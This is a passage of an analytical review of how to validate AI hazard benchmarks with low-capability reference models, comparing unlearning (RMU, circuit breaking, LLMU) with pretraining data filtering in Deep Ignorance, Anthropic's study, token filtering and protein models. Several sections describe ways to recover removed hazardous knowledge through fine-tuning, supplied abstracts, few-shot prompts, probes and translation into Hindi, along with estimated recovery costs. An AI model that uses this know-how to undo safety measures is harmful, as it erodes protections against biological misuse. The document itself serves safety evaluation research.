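Kaleem's results come from very small models and facts with one-word answers, so they may not carry over to a domain like virology. The models also learned the facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than facts learned in original training. RMU worked unusually poorly in this setting. It never lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the forget group below 99% without doing too much damage, and the Qwen3 result comes from a single run that barely met the conditions for comparison.

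The study is also a single-author preprint and needs independent replication. Kaleem has released the code and every run, which others can use to replicate it. Kaleem also reports that an earlier version had a bug that fed GPT-2 its questions at shifted positions. The bug made the present anchor appear to know only 38% of the forget group's cities, when it knew all of them. A similar mistake in a hazard evaluation could make a capable model look like a member of the low group.

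The biggest practical obstacle is obtaining a reference model that was never taught the material. *The Geometry of Ignorance* calls this prohibitively expensive at scale and proposes a measurement that doesn't need such a model. It subtracts a model's activations on an anonymised question from those on the original. These differences tend to point in similar directions if the model knows the topic and to scatter if it doesn't. The measurement separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. However, a famous character and an invented author differ in more ways than whether a model knows about them. After unlearning, the measure correlated only moderately (−0.51) with how well material in the prompt could revive the knowledge, and the sign of the correlation depended on the recovery method.

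Retraining only the last stage of a model may not produce a reference model that never learned the material either. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that were pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned on ten classes. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again without pictures of birds, and the resulting classifier labelled no birds correctly. When they copied certain internal features into it from the original classifier, its accuracy on birds rose to at least 95.7%. The copied features may account for some of that gain, but the pretrained model had probably already learned to recognise birds. A language model pretrained on text about virology has the same problem, however carefully its developer filters the fine-tuning data.

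Yang and Yeung's screening test also needs no retrained reference. It compares a model's loss on forgotten facts with its loss on similar facts that no model has learned. With invented facts, it rejected the model that retained them in all 45 cases and accepted the never-taught reference in 44. On TOFU, it rejected every unlearned model, because TOFU's answers are partly guessable and even a never-taught model has much lower loss on them than on the comparison questions. Many WMDP questions are guessable too, so a tester would probably still need a model trained from the start without the hazardous material.

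## Models trained on filtered data

A model trained from the start without hazardous text avoids the main problem with unlearning, which is that the knowledge may still be in the weights, where a tester needs probes or retraining to find it. The filtered model's weights don't contain a fact that its training text neither stated nor implied.

This is the strongest argument for using filtered models as a low-capability group, but it depends on how good the filter is. A web-scale training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and a hazardous fact can turn up in a news story or an exam question as well as in a research paper. Developers already filter the data for some models of genomes and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes two of these, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, as trained without many viral sequences.

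### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data. The researchers work mainly at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They published a shorter version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Their goal was a model that knew as little as possible of the biology in WMDP. The full filter has two stages:

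1. Keyword blocklist. A language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document, and any document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further review.
2. Classifier. A small language model called ModernBERT read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted biology. The filter removed a document if any part of it scored above about 1%, so it kept only those that looked almost certainly harmless.

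The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training run and 9.36% in annealing, a short final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" filter is just as strict in the main run but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

The blocklist flagged 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter also removed a lot of ordinary biology.

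O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, 500 billion in the main run and 50 billion in annealing. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, training settings and amount of training text. To make up for the documents removed by filtering, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

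This pair comes about as close as any so far to satisfying premise 3, that the two models are otherwise alike.

### Scores before any fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP biology in two formats. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, none of which three other models could all answer from the options alone. The other version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 25% in both formats.

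| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 33.99% | 35.37% |
| WMDP biology, each answer judged alone | 36.34% | 26.77% | 24.44% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 57.88% | 55.53% |

On tests of this length, guessing would usually score between about 22% and 28%. Both filtered models score within that range when the tester judges each answer alone, but clearly above it on multiple choice. They may still have some knowledge, or seeing the options together may help them rule some out.

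The general scores barely changed. The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage.

A filtered model might also do badly on WMDP because the filter removed multiple-choice biology questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, which they had first filtered with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

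The main weakness of this pair is that the unfiltered model also has little relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, where it scored 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 72.4%. Both models would probably fail a much harder hazard benchmark, and their equal scores wouldn't show whether it works.

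### Trying to teach the missing biology

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By their count, earlier tests of this kind on models with at least a billion parameters ran for at most 3,000 steps.

Every model's WMDP score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers call the filtered models "resistant" rather than "robust" because they expect that enough good training data would undo the filtering.

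The rise is not evidence that the filtered models were hiding anything, because the forget set could have taught them some of the answers.

In a second test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that could teach them very little about hazardous biology. Unfiltered models with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text, quickly regained their WMDP scores, while the filtered models didn't improve.

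The circuit-broken models, like the RMU model retrained on general biology, must therefore have had the knowledge in their weights. A failure to improve proves little on its own, but the record of the filtered models' training data gives a separate reason to expect that they lack the knowledge. This record serves the same purpose as the *E. coli* measurements in the Kenyan water study, because it lets researchers group the models without using their test scores.

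O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the models' activations that would produce right answers on 32 example questions, then applied the same changes while the models answered other questions. The changes were surprisingly effective on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format, though not when each answer was judged alone. The researchers suspect the changes taught the models a general way to guess.

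The researchers also had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false facts, then added these versions to the training text, hoping this would make the filtered models even harder to teach. Instead, the models' WMDP scores often went up. The researchers think the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If so, better guessing may also explain some of the improvement after fine-tuning on real papers. The filtered models may instead have kept some relevant knowledge and become better at using it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

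### When 2.9 points is 33%

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They trained pairs of models from scratch, using the same number of training examples for both models in a pair. Their filter was a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

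Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the general tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

share of above-chance score kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost one third of the above-chance score, but the raw score fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9% of its starting value. Correcting for chance is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "33%" could easily think the raw score fell much further.

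The same calculation for Deep Ignorance gives:

| Comparison | Fall in points | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, multiple choice | 2.9 | 33% |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter, multiple choice | 7.6 | 42% |
| Deep Ignorance, weak filter, multiple choice | 9.0 | 50% |
| Deep Ignorance, weak filter, answers judged alone | 9.6 | 84% |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter, answers judged alone | 11.9 | 105% |

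The last figure is above 100% because the model scored slightly below chance. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic's result looks much closer to the Deep Ignorance results as a percentage than as a drop in points, mainly because its unfiltered model started only 8.7 points above chance.

Anthropic's drop is larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, so the filter probably removed some knowledge. But it would be hard to defend putting a model in the low-capability group when it has kept two thirds of the measured knowledge.

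Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts what a model trained on the filtered data will know. One of their classifiers, a large model following written instructions, was the most accurate on test documents. But when they added it to their chosen filter as a second step, the resulting model did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, written by language models, were too different from real training text. They left the effect of fine-tuning on their filtered models to future work.

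### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. A classifier labelled each token using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. They then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. In loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it in the input.

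The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted medical text. They then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do as well as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a 30th of the computing used to train the filtered model to match document filtering, and less than a 7,000th to match token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect on larger models.

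The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other subjects.

The filtered models' written answers look more like ignorance than those of the RMU models, which produced gibberish on hazardous questions. One filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then got stuck repeating itself, but others wrote mostly coherent but false answers. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, though they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a model knows a subject just because its activations show that it recognises the topic.

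#### How well the filtering holds up

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as an RMU model. A model trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and one trained with document filtering needed one and a half times as much.

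The last figure is surprisingly low compared with the Deep Ignorance results, where document filtering resisted recovery far better than circuit breaking did. The medical models that Glarou and Jaggi trained also recovered quickly. At about one billion parameters, even the token-filtered model needed only 0.23 million tokens to recover, whereas 305 million tokens were not enough for recovery in Deep Ignorance.

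The studies differ in model size and subject, but the biggest reason for their different results is probably that they measured different things. The medical studies measured how well a model predicts medical text, which depends partly on vocabulary and style. Deep Ignorance tested whether a model can answer specialist questions, which requires knowing particular facts. The Deep Ignorance measure is more relevant to a low-capability reference group on a question-based benchmark.

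#### Mistakes in the filter

Filtering is sensitive to labelling errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this does more damage to the model's other abilities.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes easing this trade-off by training the model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the weights, then erasing that part. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than either of two data filters did for the same loss of other knowledge. But such a model was trained on the hazardous text, so it isn't a never-taught reference, and a tester would need to check it for hidden knowledge, as with an unlearned model.

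The effect of size may also reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that such models might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few examples in a prompt. They call this "U-shaped" scaling and recommend experiments on models with more than seven billion parameters. Their own largest model is far smaller, so the trend they found doesn't establish how well filtering would work on a frontier model.

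### What developers disclose

To validate a benchmark for frontier models, a tester would ideally have a frontier model and an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data. Most frontier developers do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders know little about it. In 2025, EleutherAI wrote that none of the developers who reported filtering for safety had described their methods, how much data they removed, or exactly how the filtering changed what their models could do.

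*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problem. Model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often leave out how much data the developer filtered or how much computing the filtering took. The paper also cites a study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. A developer's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore not enough to put a model in the low-capability group.

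Anthropic's study had the right design, but Chen and colleagues reported the scores of their paired models without releasing the models. For Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues publicly released the unfiltered model and several filtered versions, including an "extra weak" one whose filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main run. A tester could use the whole series to check whether a benchmark's scores fall as the filter gets stricter, which would be more informative than comparing a single pair.

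Rathi and Radford suggest a release strategy that could produce more pairs. A company that keeps its weights private would offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. It could make the capable version by training the filtered model further on the missing material, which would be cheaper than training a second model from scratch. The two models would then differ in amount of training as well as knowledge, so they would be a slightly worse match than the Deep Ignorance pair.

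### Premise 1: whether the filter targets the right capability

The Deep Ignorance filter matches WMDP biology well, perhaps too closely, because its blocklist comes from the forget set, which includes the papers behind WMDP's questions. This is less circular than unlearning, where researchers often adjust a model until its WMDP score is low. But the benchmark's own sources were still used to help define the low-capability group, so a fairer test would use questions from sources not used to build the filter.

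Filtering is a worse match for benchmarks that test skills. A classifier finds text about a subject, but Rathi and Radford note that text without any obviously dangerous knowledge may also improve a dangerous capability. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit such closely connected capabilities. In their reading, filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain and seems to fail for narrower scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxic language.

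### Premise 2: whether the filtered model lacks the capability

The evidence that a model lacks stored knowledge of hazardous topics is much stronger for the Deep Ignorance models than for the unlearned models. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on data that left out most of the relevant text, scored at chance when each answer was judged separately, and didn't score higher after training on Wikipedia.

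It remains unclear how much of the unwanted biology got through the filter. The main training set had about 410 million documents. The classifier used in the "extra weak" filter, which had an ordinary cut-off of 50%, flagged 0.94% of them, or nearly four million, as containing that biology. If the blocklist missed 2% of such documents, as it did in the test set, roughly 70,000 would have remained. This estimate is crude because real web pages may differ from the test documents, and many of the remaining documents may contain nothing that WMDP tests. Still, a larger model might learn more from them than these models did.

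The multiple-choice scores of 34% to 35% also leave some doubt, because guessing from the options may not fully explain why they differ from chance.

Premise 2 is harder to defend for a benchmark of practical assistance. The fine-tuning run in Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think collecting suitable text would be the harder part, given what WMDP cost to produce. Even without fine-tuning, a filtered model can use a paper that someone puts in the prompt.

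## What filtered models can still do

A filtered model can still answer some hazardous questions correctly. It might read the answer in a paper that a user supplies, guess it from clues in the question, infer it from related material that the filter left in the training data, or learn it in a short round of extra training. The model's residual capability is what it can still do by these routes. For a benchmark of stored knowledge, reading and guessing don't count against premise 2. Inference is harder to dismiss, because the model's weights then hold enough information to produce the answer without help.

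### Answers in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what filtered models can do with a document. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers from WMDP's biology forget set. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the paper, and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test both closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

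The filtered models did well on the open-book version even though the filter had removed facts about hazardous biology, because they could still read technical English. Any well-matched low-capability group would have that ability too.

A high open-book score shows that a model can find an answer in a text, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model could help someone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person whose search tool finds the right paper could use that paper without the model. A model might still help by explaining a paper to someone who can't follow it, or by combining several papers, but questions that are trivial to answer from the abstract don't test either ability.

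#### What circuit breaking adds

Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, so a document in the prompt can supply the missing facts. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, including text in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking still had trouble answering correctly when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer.

Circuit breaking also helped when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. These examples raised the scores of filtered models more than those of circuit-broken models, and models with both protections resisted them well. Across all the attacks, combining the two protections worked best.

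However, no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A likely reason is that fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the abstract provides the fact that the filter kept out, so the model doesn't need to learn it during fine-tuning.

For most benchmarks, it would be a mistake to add circuit breaking to a low group so that it also scores low on open-book questions, because the low score would come from suppression. A model that can't use a biology abstract is also a poor match for an unfiltered model that can. Plain filtered models allow a more useful prediction, which is that they should differ from unfiltered models on the closed-book version and score about the same on the open-book one.

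### Answers in the options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. This is probably because question writers qualify true statements more carefully than false ones. The rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores higher than both of the main filtered models and comes within seven points of the unfiltered one.

The researchers looked for questions with clues like this by giving three larger open models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably did not memorise the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

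All three models got the same 405 questions right. If they had been choosing at random, this would have happened with only about 20 of the 1,273 questions. Removing the 405 left the 868-question multiple-choice version. The scores below come from a separate analysis and differ slightly from the main results:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
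| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Surprisingly, filtering made more difference on the guessable questions than on the rest. The filtered models trail the unfiltered one by 17 and 24 points on the guessable questions, compared with about 9 points on the others. If the guessable questions required only test-taking tricks, all three models should have done about equally well, since their general abilities are similar. Some of these questions probably require biology. For example, a model that knows the subject may recognise the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Removing these questions therefore removes some evidence of what the filter achieved, along with the misleading clues.

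The 868 remaining questions still contain some clues, because a question was removed only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. The published scores imply that, without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 answered about 291 of them (33.5%) correctly, Llama 4 Scout 28.7% and OLMo 2 26.8%. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% when shown the questions, so clues in the options could explain most of their score above chance. The clues may not explain all of it, because Llama 3.3 has ten times as many parameters as the filtered models and is probably better at guessing.

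In the 1,076-question version, the model judges each answer without seeing the other three, so it can't use clues from them to rule out implausible options or pick the one that stands out. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and removed them. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version.

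But this format can also miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test and 46.3% here. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, falls from 61.0% to 36.2%, about the same as the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. Some of each drop comes from losing the clues, but a model with some relevant knowledge could still score near chance.

### Answers from related material

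Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a dangerous capability can emerge from data that has passed a filter. They cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from information scattered through their training data. Nobody has yet measured how much this matters for a realistic filter on a language model.

Models of biological sequences provide more evidence. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, from its training data.

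*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this exclusion worked, using the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its evaluation, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences and two biological properties measured in the laboratory.

#### A low score that had looked like ignorance

One of the two properties is how mutations affect viral proteins. Evo 2's predictions had a correlation of 0.034 with the laboratory results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Earlier work had taken such low scores as evidence that Evo 2 had learned little about the subject.

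Wei and colleagues got better predictions from the model in two ways. Modest further training on viral sequences raised the correlation to 0.164. A linear probe on the original model's activations, fitted to a small share of the laboratory results, reached 0.159. Both figures are close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out viral sequences.

The further training could have taught Evo 2 something new. Fitting the probe didn't change the model, so the probe is better evidence of what Evo 2 had already learned. One plausible explanation is that Evo 2 learned general rules from permitted genomes. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and fold by the same physics, so a model could learn something about them without training on any.

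However, a probe also learns from the examples used to fit it. As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. So the probe could reach roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score without any training on genomes. Evo 2's advantage was larger for the other biological property, at 77%, but that test used only a few hundred measurements, and the reported result is the best from many layers.

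The comparison with ESM-2 also sets a low bar, because ESM-2 does poorly on viral proteins compared with other protein models. An unfiltered copy of Evo 2 would be a better comparison, but Wei and colleagues didn't have one. They call the correlations modest and say their results don't show a real-world threat. Their study is good evidence that Evo 2's low score understated its knowledge, but that knowledge still seems slight.

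#### Close relatives and distant ones

Wei and colleagues also trained Evo 2 on groups of related viruses while holding some back. When they held back one species and trained on others in the same genus, the model soon predicted the unseen species about as well as it predicted ordinary permitted DNA. Training helped much less when they held back a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a sequence, fell by about 20% for the unseen genus in one family and hardly changed in the other.

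Excluding a single species would therefore achieve little if its close relatives stayed in the data. Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering fails for "niche" scientific topics. That label seems odd here, because Evo 2's developers excluded a very broad class of viruses.

#### Matched pairs of protein models

Protein models provide the comparison that is missing for Evo 2. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, from October 2026, used models of the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers trained one model on all the data and at least one without viral proteins. Protein databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so the filter could be far more complete than one for web text. The strictest version also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled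 viral ones.

The filtered models still learned something about viral proteins. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations by 0.196. For models trained without any viral proteins but with their non-viral relatives, the improvement was 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model improved by almost the same amount.

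Further training on permitted data had a similar partial effect. The researchers trained the largest strictly filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09.

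More specific knowledge seems to require data on the viruses themselves. Filtering out only some viral families mostly did not affect performance on the others. This fits the Evo 2 results, where training transferred well between close relatives and poorly between distant ones.

The effect of filtering also varies widely between viral families. For the largest model, a single family accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting viral sequences. The unfiltered model had predicted this family best, and it was also the only one with a clear drop in performance on mutations. A tester could therefore find a large average gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model even though they perform almost equally on most of the subject.

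### What it costs to restore the missing knowledge

Filtering made a bigger difference in larger protein models, because the unfiltered models improved more with size than the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The protein study also cites work by Roland and colleagues that found it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

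The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered protein models on the sequences that the filter had removed. They measured how much computing each model needed to predict a set of held-out viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart. They estimated the cost for the largest model by assuming $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, and the table applies the same rate to the others:

| Parameters | Computing needed (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost |
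|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 | less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

Restoring the ability to predict mutation effects cost less, roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

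The protein study suggests that recovery could take enough computing to be a real obstacle in much larger models. That is possible, but part of the increase with model size is simply because larger models use more computing per token. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the next one down, which could account for most of the difference in the computing needed for recovery between the two.

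Studies of language models don't show that larger models consistently need more training to recover filtered capabilities. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas the larger protein models needed a larger share. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiments, fine-tuning took 0.13 million tokens of text for a model with 113 million parameters and 0.10 million for one nine times as large.

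Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies measure recovery. Both language-model studies gave larger models more training text, while the protein study gave every model the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the share of original training needed for recovery fell about twelvefold between the smallest and largest models, but the amount of fine-tuning text fell by only a quarter. The amount of text or computing is therefore a better measure than the share for comparing recovery between studies.

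#### The $100 estimate for Deep Ignorance

The protein study also estimates that reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours of fine-tuning on two H200 chips, which the study treats as the total for four runs. At $5 per chip-hour, one run would then cost roughly $50. If each run took 17 hours, one run would cost $170.

In either case, the estimate covers only a partial reversal of the filtering, because the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after these runs.

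The estimate also assumes that the person already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues had WMDP's forget set, which contains 24,453 papers. They think collecting data of similar quality could require a lot of expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times as much as the computing. Text with genuinely dangerous information might be even harder to collect, though they note that nobody knows how much effort an effective dataset would need.

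Protein sequences are different because most of the relevant ones are public. The $79 figure leaves out the work of finding and preparing them, but that work is probably a much smaller part of the total.

These costs matter if a benchmark measures practical assistance rather than stored knowledge. On such a benchmark, a filtered protein model with public weights would not count as low-capability for any user who can fine-tune it. Whether a filtered language model counts depends mainly on whether the user can afford to supply the missing text.

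### How far the sequence results apply to language models

The amount of training needed for recovery probably doesn't carry over directly between protein models and language models. The protein study measured how well a model predicts sequences, which is closer to predicting medical text than to answering specialist questions. Filtered language models recovered much faster at predicting medical text than at answering specialist questions.

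Transfer from related material may also work differently in language models than in models trained on viral sequences. Related viruses resemble each other because they share ancestors, so a permitted sequence can be nearly a copy of an excluded one. Facts in text vary much more in how easily they can be inferred from related material. Some, such as founding dates, are arbitrary, while others, such as the likely result of a laboratory procedure, might follow from general principles. A filtered language model could therefore do well on some parts of a hazard benchmark through inference and lack the knowledge needed for others.

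Two differences suggest that language models would keep more of the excluded capability than protein models do. Web text has no reliable label for hazardous content, so a text filter will miss some of it. Language models can also use documents in the prompt, which the protein models in the study could not. The protein study notes that, for the same reason, filtering might be less effective on protein models with access to a database of related sequences.

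The evidence from sequence models is also narrow. Wei and colleagues tested only Evo 2, and the protein researchers used one design and trained only one model per combination of size and filter. They trained for less time than the developers of the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have widened the gap.

The warning about low scores should still apply to language models. Evo 2's output suggested almost no knowledge of viral mutations, but a probe found some in its activations. The Deep Ignorance models' near-chance scores also measure only their output. Probing these models on independent hazardous facts, with the unfiltered model and an unrelated model as controls, would help show whether their activations contain knowledge that their answers don't reveal.

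## How a flawed low group distorts the verdict on a benchmark

Known-groups validation depends on the gap between the average scores of the capable models and the low group. Some flaws in the low group shrink this gap and others widen it, so two opposing flaws can cancel out and leave the gap looking right.

### Suppressed models can favour the weaker test

In an invented example, capable models score 60% on a benchmark and models without the knowledge it tests score 30%. A tester assembles a low group, but a share *q* of its models still hold the knowledge and only suppress it.

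If the benchmark draws out suppressed knowledge, these models score 60% like the capable ones, and the gap is

60 − [60*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 30(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 0.5, the gap is 15 points. A second benchmark asks only plain questions and fails to draw the knowledge out. On that one, the suppressed models score 30%, and the gap is 30 points whatever the value of *q*:

| Gap in points (invented) | Whole low group lacks the knowledge | Half of it suppresses the knowledge |
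|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that draws out hidden knowledge | 30 | 15 |
| Benchmark that does not | 30 | 30 |

With the half-suppressed group, the second benchmark looks twice as good as the first because it misses the group's remaining knowledge, which the first one detects.

This undermines both premise 2, that the modified models lack the capability, and premise 4, that the benchmark draws out what each model can do. If only premise 2 fails, the gap drops to 15 points and the tester has a reason to investigate. If premise 4 fails too, the gap is 30 points, the same as when both premises hold.

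Most real tests would recover some but not all of the hidden knowledge. If a benchmark recovers a share *r* of the suppressed models' missing 30 points, the gap is 30(1 − *qr*). The tester can work out only the product *qr* from the gap. A gap of 15 points could mean that half the low group is suppressed and the test recovers all of the missing points, or that the whole group is suppressed and the test recovers half of them.

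The first benchmark, which is the better one, looks even worse when the gap between groups is measured in standard deviations. If scores among models of the same kind have a standard deviation of 5 points, the second benchmark separates the groups by 6 standard deviations. The first separates them by only about 1.3, because its low group now has some models scoring near 30% and others near 60%.

A developer who uses the score gap between the two groups to choose questions could also make the benchmark worse. Suppressed models correctly answer the questions that draw out their hidden knowledge, so those questions do little to separate the groups. A developer who drops questions with poor item discrimination would remove them.

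#### A gap too wide for ignorance

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) report a real case of this kind. They applied their version of the unlearning method LLMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, combining gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. The model's WMDP biology score fell from 71.0% to 3.0%.

Ignorance can explain at most 46 points of the 68-point gap, because a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. The other 22 points came from questions that the model didn't answer, which counted as wrong. The published figures imply that it answered only about 5% of the questions, and it got 59.4% of those right. These may have been unusually easy questions, but 59.4% is still far above chance.

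When Doshi and Stickland translated the questions into Hindi, the same unlearned model scored 37.4%. The original model would probably do worse in Hindi than in English, so the gaps between the two models in each language aren't directly comparable. But a tester who chose the version with the larger gap would very likely pick the English one, which drew out far less of the unlearned model's remaining knowledge.

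### General damage widens the gap

A low group can also score badly because unlearning has damaged the models' general ability. In a second invented example, an unmodified model scores 60% on hazard questions and 62% on harmless biology. After unlearning, it scores 35% and 40%. The part of the drop that is specific to hazardous knowledge is

(60 − 35) − (62 − 40) = 25 − 22 = 3 points

A tester who ran only the hazard questions would see a large gap of 25 points, but almost any biology test would have shown a similar gap, including one about photosynthesis. The remaining 3 points may not be real, because with 500 questions in each set, random variation alone could move this figure by 8 or 9 points in either direction.

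Premise 3, that the two models are otherwise alike, has failed here. The tester can detect the failure only with a suitable set of harmless questions. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, give three criteria for choosing such a set:

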